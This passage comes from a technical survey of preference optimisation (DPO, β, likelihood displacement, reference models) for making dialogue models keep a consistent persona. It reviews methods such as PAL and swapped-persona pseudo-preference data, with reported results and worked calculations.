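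Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, HyPO, which uses the reference on pairs where it favours the chosen reply and treats it as neutral on the rest. In the worked example, where the reference favours the rejected reply by 5, HyPO starts from a margin of −5 instead of 0. With β = 0.1, this raises the starting weight from 0.5 to 0.62. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. But if humans wrote the chosen replies in a persona data set and a model wrote the rejected ones, the reference would probably favour most of the rejected replies. HyPO would then be almost reference-free, and its benchmark results might not carry over.

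A developer can also use a better model as the reference. Liu and colleagues tried this with two models, choosing the best β for each combination.

| Reference model | Mistral 7B trained with DPO | Tulu 2 7B trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 16.3 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.4 | 11.2 |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family (Tulu 2 is based on Llama 2), and did worse with the other reference than with its own SFT model. Llama 3 70B was the strongest reference, scoring 34.4 on its own, but it helped Mistral less than a weaker model from Mistral's own family did. For a persona model, the natural reference would be a larger model from the same family, fine-tuned on persona dialogue. The best β in the successful combinations was 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the SFT model was the reference,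 so changing the reference means searching for β again.

### Two readings of β

Researchers' descriptions of β seem to contradict each other. According to *Pre-DPO*, a large β imposes a strong constraint that can limit improvement, while a small one can let the model degrade. *SP^2DPO* (2026) says almost the opposite, that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) also treats a larger β as more pressure to fit the preferences. *RbtAct* (2026) says β controls the sharpness of the preference.

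"Sharpness" refers to the sigmoid. β multiplies the margin, so with a larger β the predicted preference rises more steeply as the margin grows, and a smaller margin gives the same preference. For a 90% preference, β times the margin must equal $\ln 9\approx 2.2$, which requires a margin of about 22 at β = 0.1 but only 4.4 at β = 0.5. The odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one must therefore grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, at β = 0.1 and $9^2=81$ at β = 0.5. In this sense, a smaller β lets the policy move further.

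β also multiplies the gradient. The table shows $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, the rate at which the loss falls as the margin $m$ grows, for two values that persona experiments have used.

| Margin | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 22 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |

At the start, the larger β gives a gradient five times as strong. The two gradients are equal at a margin of about 5, and above that margin the smaller β gives the stronger gradient. The description in *SP^2DPO* therefore fits early training, and the one in *Pre-DPO* fits the eventual optimum.

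*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that lowering β can keep a model closer to the reference, the reverse of the expected effect. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. At β = 0.0005, the model stayed close to the reference because the gradient was too weak to move it. It drifted furthest at β = 0.002, where the divergence was 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01.

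Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training effectively stops once the gradient on a pair falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)=\tau$ gives the final margin

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right).$$

If β is no more than $2\tau$, training stops before the first update. Above $2\tau$, the final margin increases until β reaches about $4.6\tau$, then decreases. The formula matches the shape of the experimental results, though $\tau$ was estimated from the same experiments. Optimisers such as AdamW, which most developers use, rescale the steps and hide much of the effect, except when β is very small. A developer who lowers β to let the policy move further should check that it has moved.

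The training loss is a poor check on divergence from the reference model because it depends only on β times the margin. A loss of 0.513 corresponds to a margin of 4 at β = 0.1 but only 0.8 at β = 0.5. Kruzhilov found runs with almost identical loss curves whose divergence from the reference differed several-fold. His alternative loss has the same optimum as DPO but removes the direct effect of β on the size of the updates.

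The optimal margins of 22 and 4.4 assume that one person in ten would choose the other reply. Where the label only records a reply's source, the optimal margin may have no limit, and β then matters mainly through the gradient. A pair's gradient weight still falls from 0.5 to 0.1 by the time its margin reaches those same values, so a larger β tends to stop the policy sooner.

### What happens when researchers vary β

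The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues also measured how sensitive DPO is to β, using each SFT model as its own reference.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output |

Both models did best with β well below the usual 0.1, but halving β from its best value made Tulu 2 worse than it was before DPO. The policy's accuracy at ranking the pairs didn't reveal this decline, since it kept rising as β fell, even at 0.005. The token probabilities were more informative, because a smaller β produced more extreme changes on a small set of tokens. If a token's log-probability falls by 10, it becomes about 22,000 times less likely, and nothing in the loss prevents this because the loss depends only on the sum of the log-ratios over the whole reply.

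The best value of β varies across later results. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that β = 0.2 worked best for deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, though the differences between values were modest. In that task, the chosen and rejected replies were just the correct and incorrect labels.

Reply length may explain some of this variation, because the margin is a sum over tokens. A margin of 22 is about 0.07 per token over 300 tokens, but 2.2 per token over a ten-token persona reply, which is enough to change a token's probability ninefold. So short replies probably need a larger β than the long answers in instruction data, and the values of 0.01 and 0.02 from Liu and colleagues may be too small for PersonaChat.

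Other methods adjust β during training. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β-DPO, from 2024, as setting β according to the quality of the preference pairs and filtering out outliers. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair after checking how small changes in β affect that pair. *SP^2DPO* instead uses a language model to assess each pair before training. This could suit persona data, where preferring the curry reply to the steak reply is a matter of consistency, while preferring it to the generic reply is partly a matter of taste.

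### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

As the worked example showed, the loss can fall while both replies lose probability. If the log-probabilities in that example moved from −20 (chosen) and −15 (rejected) to −24 and −23, the margin would still be 4, but the chosen reply would be about 55 ($e^4$) times less likely than before training.

The lost probability has to go to replies outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the replies that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, as "Chickpea curry" would be compared with "Lentil curry", and catastrophic if they are much worse, as the steak would be.

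They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and a vector for the text so far. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In this invented example, the first number in each token's vector measures how affirmative the token is, and the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 0).

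| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"Never" is more negative than "No", so moving from one towards the other also moves towards "Yes". The margin increases as intended while the chosen answer loses probability. (Real training also changes the token vectors, which this calculation holds fixed.)

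Razin and colleagues then trained models to refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70% of the training pairs, both replies were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. A persona data set could have the same problem if both replies in a pair are in character and a scorer picks the slightly better one. For example, training on pairs of vegetarian answers might make a model less likely to answer as a vegetarian.

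They trace the effect to pairs whose replies have similar internal representations, as measured by a score called CHES. Training on high-scoring pairs made the chosen replies less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other didn't predict the effect. So close wording doesn't necessarily make a pair such as "I had a curry" and "I had a steak" dangerous, but its CHES score would be worth checking.

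A long rejected reply also tends to raise the CHES score, because the internal representations of different replies usually point in broadly similar directions. Pairs in which the chosen reply is a short human one and the rejected reply is a longer model one could therefore be prone to displacement.

Later studies found the effect in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected replies also falls on a test set. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens, which fits the extreme token changes that Liu and colleagues saw. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a training step raises a reply's probability if it wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it otherwise. A generic reply that beats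 contradictory ones but loses to specific ones could therefore lose probability despite winning most of its comparisons.

*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that handles images and text. The chosen reply's implicit reward rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reply's fell to −25. But a positive implicit reward means the chosen reply was still more likely than under the reference model. It had lost only part of an earlier gain, which isn't displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

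Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which applies the penalty only to replies in the pairs. If $t$ is a reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, the reply's contribution to the penalty is proportional to $t\log t$. This is negative at its lowest point, $t=1/e$ (about 0.37), so the second objective rewards the policy for making these replies less likely. If some other reply has at least as high a reward, the optimum leaves every reply in the pairs with at most 37% of its probability under the reference. This shows only that the loss permits displacement, because the same loss also follows from the original objective.

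Llama 3 8B Instruct was also trained with DPO on summaries, with β = 0.01. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. DPO helped little here even at its best, so the result is better evidence of the danger of training too long than of DPO's usual benefit.

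### Keeping the chosen reply likely

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, as in *RbtAct*:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid C,P)\big],$$

with a small $\lambda$. This makes it costly for the chosen reply to lose probability, whatever happens to the margin. For persona models, the drawback is that it brings back the dilution problem of SFT.

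Other methods act only when there is a problem. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant that prevents the chosen reply's probability from decreasing. It also proposes a gate that weakens the push against the rejected reply depending on the current probabilities. Pipano and colleagues' loss, SquaredPO, replaces the penalty with one that is lowest when a reply keeps its original probability. In effect, it divides β by the ratio of the policy's probability for a reply to the reference model's, so if the chosen reply becomes 55 times less likely, its β becomes 55 times larger. SquaredPO's win rate stayed at about 51% even after four passes. Chosen replies still lost probability on average, but less than with DPO.

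In the refusal experiment, filtering the data and adding an SFT term both prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. It kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, corrected for length. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the data would leave very few pairs in a small persona set, so it may be better to create pairs with more distinct responses from the start.

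Displacement isn't always worth preventing. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following despite it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to worse results in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. Small talk allows many good replies, so lost probability is more likely to go to an acceptable one. A developer can plot the log-ratios of chosen and rejected replies separately to see whether the chosen replies are losing probability, and read new replies from the model to see what has replaced them.

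### Longer replies

DPO can make replies longer even with a reference model. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the average length rose from 205 to 359. Among the tokens they examined, the end-of-reply token lost the most probability, and it lost more when β was smaller. The log-ratio is also a sum over tokens, so the same gain per token adds up to more in a longer reply. A gain of 0.05 per token comes to 0.5 over 10 tokens and 2 over 40.

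The preference labels can add to the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two summaries, it preferred longer, more repetitive ones than people did. When they changed the prompt to ask about conciseness too, DPO's win rate in one comparison with PPO rose from 47% to 54%, closer to the 58% that human judges gave it. An LLM judge that labels persona pairs could have the same bias, and a longer reply also has more room to mention the persona.

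Whether DPO favours shorter or longer replies depends on the data. If the chosen replies are short human turns and the rejected ones are longer model outputs, the model may learn to prefer short replies. It could then lower the loss through length alone, without learning much about the persona.

The most direct remedy is to match the lengths of the chosen and rejected replies when building the pairs. For existing data, R-DPO, which Yuan and colleagues also cite, corrects for length within the loss, and SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens. A larger β also limits the change in length, but it limits what the model learns about the persona as well. The evaluation should always report reply length alongside persona consistency, since longer replies alone can raise the C score.

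## PAL: human replies against replies written without the persona

In Li and colleagues' Persona-Aware Alignment framework (PAL), the chosen reply in each preference pair is a human reply from an existing dialogue data set. The model itself writes the rejected reply, without seeing the persona. Building the pairs therefore requires no ranking, labelling or scorer, although PAL still uses a classifier to decide when to stop training.

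### Two training stages and a two-step reply

The first stage is SFT on two tasks at once. In persona selection, the model reads the persona and the history and outputs the persona line that suits the next reply, or "No persona data needed" if none does. In reply generation, it writes the reply from the same input. Li and colleagues phrase both tasks as ordinary text prompts, so they can train the model on both with a single next-token loss. They added the selection task because usually only one line of a persona is relevant to a given turn, and the others can mislead the model. With the vegetarian persona, for example, the model should select the line about being a vegetarian for a question about dinner, but no line for "Did you sleep well?"

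The second stage is DPO, with the human reply as the chosen response. The stage-one model generates the rejected response from the dialogue history and an instruction to reply, without the persona. It may write something generic or invent a fact that contradicts the persona, such as the steak. Sometimes its reply will still fit the persona, because the history includes the speaker's own earlier turns. If the speaker has already mentioned giving up meat, the model can mention a curry without seeing the persona. Li and colleagues keep such pairs because they assume that human replies generally fit the persona better.

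The trained model replies in two steps. It first selects a persona line, then receives a second prompt containing the whole persona and the selected line, labelled as the most related one. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the selected line with a random one and skipping the selection altogether. Both changes gave worse results.

### Data, settings and the C score

| Setting | Stage one (SFT) | Stage two (DPO) |
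|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat examples | 65,719 | 6,500 |
| Baidu-Persona-Chat examples (Chinese) | 353,016 | 14,000 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Training length | 10 passes through the data | Up to 30,000 steps |
| β | – | 0.1 |

The DPO examples come from part of the validation data, which the model did not train on in stage one. If the model had already learned the human replies to those dialogues, it might reproduce parts of them even without the persona, and the two replies in a pair would differ too little.

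Even with one pair per step, 30,000 steps would go through the 6,500 English pairs more than four times. That is a lot for DPO, since in the summarisation experiment by Pipano and colleagues, the model was already worse than its starting point after two passes. The loss has no natural stopping point either, because the labels always favour the human reply. Li and colleagues stop training early, based on the C score on 1,301 validation examples (3,027 for Chinese).

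For a persona with lines $p_1,\dots,p_l$ and a reply $y$, the C score is

$$C(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\text{NLI}(p_i,y),$$

where NLI is the classifier's verdict on each line (1, 0 or −1, as before). The published figure is the average over the test replies. The classifier is a RoBERTa model that Li and colleagues trained on general NLI data and then on the persona data sets. It is slightly less accurate in Chinese (82.3%) than in English (84.1%).

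The metric comes from *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (Lin, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). There, the reply has to entail the persona line, whereas in the PAL paper's formula the persona line has to entail the reply. Taken literally, the PAL formula would give no credit to most replies that add anything new. For example, "I have a dog" does not entail "I have a dog and I love Florida". The published scores show that the classifier doesn't apply the definition that strictly.

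### Results in English and Chinese

Li and colleagues applied PAL to GPT-2, DialoGPT (a variant of GPT-2 adapted to dialogue) and Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares PAL's C scores with those of prompt tuning, which adapts a model by training a small set of added parameters. DialoGPT has no Chinese version.

| Data | Method | GPT-2 | DialoGPT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat, original | Prompt tuning | 0.454 | 0.445 | 0.642 |
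| | PAL | 0.811 | 0.585 | 0.909 |
| PersonaChat, revised | Prompt tuning | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.466 |
| | PAL | 0.427 | 0.349 | 0.625 |
| Baidu-Persona-Chat | Prompt tuning | 0.526 | – | 0.913 |
| | PAL | 0.576 | – | 0.982 |

PAL did better than prompt tuning in every case, though the gains in Chinese were small. It wasn't always the best method. On the revised personas, GPT-2 scored slightly higher (0.440) with a technique that picks trained prompts to suit each conversation. GPT-3.5 reached 0.884 on the original PersonaChat with no training, using only two example dialogues in its prompt.

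On the original personas, PAL increased DialoGPT's overlap with human replies by less, in absolute terms, than it did for the other two English models. DialoGPT's outputs also sometimes included stray words such as "kitten". Li and colleagues attribute these problems to its small pretraining set of 1.8 billion tokens, compared with 40 billion for GPT-2. The size of that set can't be the whole explanation, since DialoGPT is itself a variant of GPT-2. Li and colleagues also suggest that DialoGPT was biased by its training data, which came mainly from Reddit.

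Two annotators also rated 100 replies from each system for persona consistency, on a scale from 1 to 3. On the original PersonaChat, Llama averaged 2.82 with PAL and 2.69 with prompt tuning. Over 200 ratings, the difference totals 26 points. Li and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but it is much less pronounced than the difference in C score. Coherence hardly differed (2.49 against 2.45). In Chinese, the consistency ratings were 2.74 and 2.68. DialoGPT with PAL scored 2.00, slightly below the 2.01 of untrained DialoGPT.

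C scores are only moderately correlated with annotators' consistency ratings, at about 0.48 across the 27 systems with both figures for the original PersonaChat. GPT-2 with PAL has a much higher C score than Llama with prompt tuning (0.811 against 0.642), but the annotators rated it less consistent (2.27 against 2.69). Among the DialoGPT systems, the one with the lowest C score (0.085) received the highest rating (2.13). A large gain in one measure therefore needn't mean a large gain in the other.

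### What the DPO stage adds

Li and colleagues removed parts of PAL one at a time to find out which ones matter. BLEU-1 in this table measures how many words a reply shares with the human reply.

| Training | GPT-2: C score | GPT-2: BLEU-1 | Llama: C score | Llama: BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.333 | 5.97 | 0.611 | 3.11 |
| Full PAL | 0.811 | 17.05 | 0.909 | 25.12 |
| No DPO | 0.521 | 14.45 | 0.641 | 22.03 |
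| Human replies alone instead of pairs | 0.476 | 14.15 | 0.442 | 19.29 |
| No selection task in stage one | 0.726 | 16.49 | 0.798 | 16.98 |
| No stage one | 0.391 | 16.03 | 0.625 | 5.57 |

Adding DPO raises the C score by 0.29 for GPT-2 and 0.27 for Llama. Adding the selection task raises it by 0.09 and 0.11. Most of the gain on this measure therefore comes from DPO. The human ratings can't confirm this, because the annotators never compared PAL with and without DPO. They compared it with prompt tuning, which lacks DPO, the selection task and the two-step reply.

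The most informative row is the one for human replies alone, where the second stage trains on the same human replies as PAL but without the rejected ones. This version scores lower than the model with no second stage, which suggests that the extra human data doesn't explain PAL's gain.

Something else also seems to have gone wrong with Llama. After training on more human replies, its output shared fewer words with human replies, and its score for two-word sequences fell from 12.91 to 8.53. It may have overfitted to the 6,500 examples, or the extra training on writing replies may have weakened its ability to select persona lines. The drop from 0.909 to 0.442 therefore overstates what the rejected replies contribute. GPT-2 gives a cleaner comparison because its word overlap hardly changed, and it still scores 0.811 with the rejected replies and 0.476 without them.

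DPO also depends on stage one. With DPO alone, Llama's C score is almost the same as the untrained model's. For GPT-2, DPO alone raised word overlap from 5.97 to 16.03, nearly as high as with the full method, but raised the C score only from 0.333 to 0.391. Training on the pairs made GPT-2 sound like the people in PersonaChat much more than it made the model use the persona.

Both GPT-2 and Llama adapted poorly to the persona after too few DPO steps and got worse again after too many, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

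PAL describes PPO as a possible way to train on the pairs, but adopts DPO as simpler and more efficient without running PPO or measuring its efficiency. The efficiency claim is plausible, since DPO needs fewer networks, but PAL provides no evidence for it. It also does not show whether PPO would have produced a more consistent model.

### Why the rejected replies matter

The comparison with human replies alone seems to conflict with a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies when a developer keeps the chosen replies fixed and has the current policy write new rejected replies throughout training. In that case, DPO with a small β is almost the same as SFT on the chosen replies plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

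The reason is easiest to see at the start, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. On average, a training step moves the policy in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid C,P)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid C,P)\big]\Big).$$

If the rejected replies are samples from the policy itself, given the same prompt, the second average is

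$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid C,P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid C,P)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid C,P)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Only the first average remains, and it is the SFT gradient. Experiments by Pan and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general instructions. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was 12.7 before training. SFT on the chosen answers raised it to 35.8, and DPO with fresh rejected answers raised it to 37.6.

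In PAL, the second average doesn't vanish, because the model writes the rejected replies without the persona while the loss computes their probabilities with it. Writing $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid C)$ for the stage-one model without the persona, and treating the rejected replies as samples from it, the average is

$$-\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid C)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid C,P)\big).$$

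Subtracting it makes this divergence larger. So PAL's first steps combine SFT on human replies with a push away from what the model would say without a persona. SFT on the human replies alone lacks this push, which would explain its lower C score.

Pan and colleagues also found that the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. When the chosen answer was the best available, replacing the worst rejected answer with a fairly good one lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.5 to 33.6. Improving the chosen answer while always rejecting the worst one raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. This is compatible with PAL, because the rejected answers in Pan and colleagues' study varied in general quality, as measured by a reward model, whereas PAL's rejected replies lack one specific thing that the model is supposed to learn.

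The pairs differ in another way, however: people wrote the chosen replies and a model wrote the rejected ones. The optimum of the DPO loss depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions, which for PAL splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(y\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(y\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C)}.$$

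The second factor measures how much more likely the persona makes a reply. The first factor compares how likely people and the model are to write the reply when both have the persona. It would equal 1 if stage one had taught the model to imitate people perfectly. Otherwise, it reflects every remaining difference, including persona use the model hasn't learned yet, length, slang, spelling and punctuation. The loss does not separate the differences the developer cares about from the others.

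The difference between the human and generated replies could be large. Li and colleagues generate text by always taking the most probable next token. If they generated the rejected replies this way too, those replies would be more predictable than human ones, and the policy could widen its margins by learning to be less predictable. The results for the GPT-2 model without stage one suggest that some of this happened. Using rejected replies that people wrote for other personas would remove the difference.

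With β = 0.1, the optimum raises both factors to the tenth power, so PAL can overshoot the human replies it learns from, and it may have done so. Human replies in PersonaChat have a C score of 0.33 by Lin and colleagues' classifier, and about 0.55 by the counts in *MoCoRP*. Both models trained on human replies alone fall within this range, at 0.476 and 0.442, while Llama with PAL scores 0.909. Scores from different classifiers aren't strictly comparable, and Li and colleagues don't report a C score for the human replies. But the version with the lower score could quite possibly mention its persona about as often as people do.

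### When a persona fact isn't needed

PAL's own example of a good reply shows the problem with a higher C score. The persona is someone who works in healthcare, is five feet tall, has a dog named Pedro, likes muffins and loves film. The partner, a vet who has already mentioned having a dog, says they live in Florida, where there are many doctors. All three English models trained with PAL generate replies that express love for Florida and then mention the persona's dog. GPT-2, for instance, generates: "I love florida. By the way, I have a dog named pedro."

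All three replies have a C score of 1, and both annotators gave them full marks for persona consistency. Li and colleagues consider the dog relevant because the conversation involves vets and doctors. That defence is reasonable, as the speakers had talked about dogs a few turns earlier. Still, the partner's last message is about Florida, and "By the way" is an odd way to answer it. Llama's reply continues with "Do you have any pet?", although the partner has just said they have one. Both annotators still gave the reply full marks for coherence.

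The classifier also seems to make mistakes in this example. The untrained Llama's reply describes a nurse living in Texas and gets −1. Neither detail is in the persona, but neither contradicts it, and nurses work in healthcare. Gemini Flash's reply includes both the healthcare job and the height of five feet, but gets 0. This reply is longer than the others, and a classifier trained mainly on short sentences may miss facts in longer text. If so, the C score is biased against the commercial models, whose replies tend to be longer.

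Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) tested how the C score changes when a persona fact is out of place, in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*. They divided PersonaChat turns by whether the topic of the partner's last message matched any persona line, then varied how much of the persona the prompt contained. The figures are averages for four general-purpose language models, which received different prompts but no further training.

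| Persona in the prompt | Topic matches a line | Topic matches no line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| Only the matching lines | 0.622 | – |
| Matching lines, if any, and one irrelevant line | 0.754 | 0.517 |
| All lines | 0.868 | 0.919 |

With the whole persona in the prompt, the models had higher C scores on turns where no persona line was relevant than on turns where one was. When some lines were relevant, adding irrelevant ones still raised the score. A developer who chose a system by its C score would therefore pick the one that brings up its persona most, whatever the conversation is about.

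Shin and colleagues also compared the metric with human judgements of whether a reply used the persona appropriately, and found essentially no correlation (0.026). Their own alternative, which compares the topics of the reply and the partner's last message, reached only 0.093. Such low correlations for every metric suggest that the human judgements are noisy. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that judging relevance by the last message alone is too strict, because people often change the subject. By that standard, the mention of Pedro would count as overuse even if a reader found the reply charming.

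This problem predates DPO. In *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning*, Lee, Lee and Gan (2021) trained a model both to reply and to reconstruct the persona from the conversation. When its partner said that their mother was a doctor, one version replied, "sure, i pick him up for church every sunday with my ford pickup". The reply includes two persona facts but makes no sense as a response.

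This matters twice in PAL, which uses the same score to decide when to stop training and to evaluate the result. Luck in choosing the stopping point is a minor concern. If the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of about 0.7, the average over 1,301 validation replies has a standard error of about 0.02, far less than the gain from DPO. Bias is a larger concern. If one checkpoint brings up the persona at the right moments and another does so at every opportunity, early stopping on the C score favours the second, and the test then counts this as an improvement. Stage one teaches the model that some turns need no persona line, but a reply that leaves the persona out will usually score 0.

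The classifier thus serves partly as a reward model, since it selects among the models that training produces. It never enters the loss, so the policy can't exploit its errors step by step as it could with PPO. Song and colleagues evaluated with a second classifier, and PAL could do the same, but another NLI classifier would probably also reward unnecessary persona facts. Human ratings of coherence at several stopping points would be a better check.

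Li and colleagues score single replies to human-written histories, so their results don't show whether a model trained with PAL would keep mentioning the dog, Pedro. Scoring whole conversations would help only if the metric also penalised repetition. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) averages the C score over every turn, so a model could earn a point each time it mentioned Pedro.

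### Pairs without human replies

*Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (Ji, Lian and colleagues, 2025) also withholds the persona to produce rejected replies, but has the model write the chosen ones as well. The paper calls its method contrastive learning, but the loss is exactly the DPO loss, with the persona in the prompt for both replies. Because the model writes both replies, the difference between human and machine text disappears, and the ratio in the formula above reduces to its second factor, the effect of the persona.

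Before each reply, the model writes and answers five questions about its character and the conversation, such as who the other speaker is and how the character feels about them. Ji and colleagues call this a chain of persona. The smaller models couldn't always follow the format, so they first learned it from 1,000 examples written by a GPT model. During DPO, the model generates new preference pairs after each pass through the data.

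The chosen and rejected texts both include the questions and answers, so these also contribute to the log-ratios. A missing persona is most obvious there, because a model without one has little basis for answering questions about its character's feelings. Much of the margin may therefore come from the questions and answers rather than from the reply that the user sees.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters. A reward model trained for the benchmark scores the replies on several aspects of character consistency, and the table gives the averages.

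| Training | Baichuan2 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the profile in the prompt | 2.700 | 2.540 |
| SFT on the benchmark's dialogues | 2.742 | 2.551 |
| Chain of persona without DPO | 2.712 | 2.556 |
| DPO without chain of persona | 2.734 | 2.587 |
| Both | 2.799 | 2.616 |

DPO added 0.087 for Baichuan2 and 0.060 for Qwen on top of the chain of persona. Despite these small gains, the score for describing the character's actions and expressions, which the benchmark's dialogues put in brackets, fell from 2.840 to 2.454 for Baichuan2 and from 2.605 to 2.144 for Qwen.

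Human evaluators still preferred the trained models overall. In 500 comparisons for each model, they chose the trained Baichuan2 262 times and the original 195 times, and the trained Qwen 303 times and the original 60 times. The rest were ties. As with PAL, they compared the complete method with a model that used no part of it, so we can't attribute their preference to DPO alone.

The method also appeared to work for new characters. After training on 60 characters, Baichuan2 scored 2.749 and Qwen 2.596 on the other 17. However, the paper's scores for the untrained models on these 17 characters are identical to those on the full test set, to three decimal places. The full-set scores may have been reused, in which case the trained and untrained models were compared on different sets of characters and the gain is uncertain.

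## Rejected replies from swapped personas, compared with PPO

Takayama and colleagues produce rejected replies by giving the model the wrong persona, whereas Li and colleagues withhold the persona. Takayama's team also ran PPO, which the PAL experiments left out, so their results give some evidence on whether dropping reinforcement learning makes a model less consistent.

### A reply written for someone else

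For each turn in a persona dialogue, the method draws a persona $P'$ at random from another dialogue. The SFT model replies to the original dialogue history as $P'$, and its reply becomes the rejected one. The human reply is the chosen one. No person or classifier compares the two, so Takayama and colleagues call the result pseudo-preference data.

Suppose a character owns a cat and the partner asks about pets. The human player mentions the cat, but the model, given a dog owner's persona, says it has two dogs. That reply is fluent and on topic, and its only fault is that it belongs to a different character. A model with no persona might have said "No pets, how about you?", so swapping personas should produce more outright contradictions than withholding them. A swap won't always produce a contradiction, because the borrowed persona may not mention pets, or the history may already mention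 the cat and a capable model might stick to that.

Swapping personas also keeps the prompt in its usual form. A model that has always had a persona in its prompt may write oddly without one, and DPO could then train it to avoid the odd writing rather than replies that lack the persona.

Both log-ratios in the loss use the assigned persona $P$. Averaged over the borrowed personas, the rejected replies have the distribution $\bar\pi(y\mid C)=\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P')]$. The ratio that determines the optimum again splits into two factors:

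$$\frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(y\mid C,P)}{\bar\pi(y\mid C)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(y\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)}{\bar\pi(y\mid C)}.$$

The first factor is the same as for PAL. The second measures how much more likely the reply is under this persona than under a random one. It is large for "I have a cat" and close to 1 for "How are you?"

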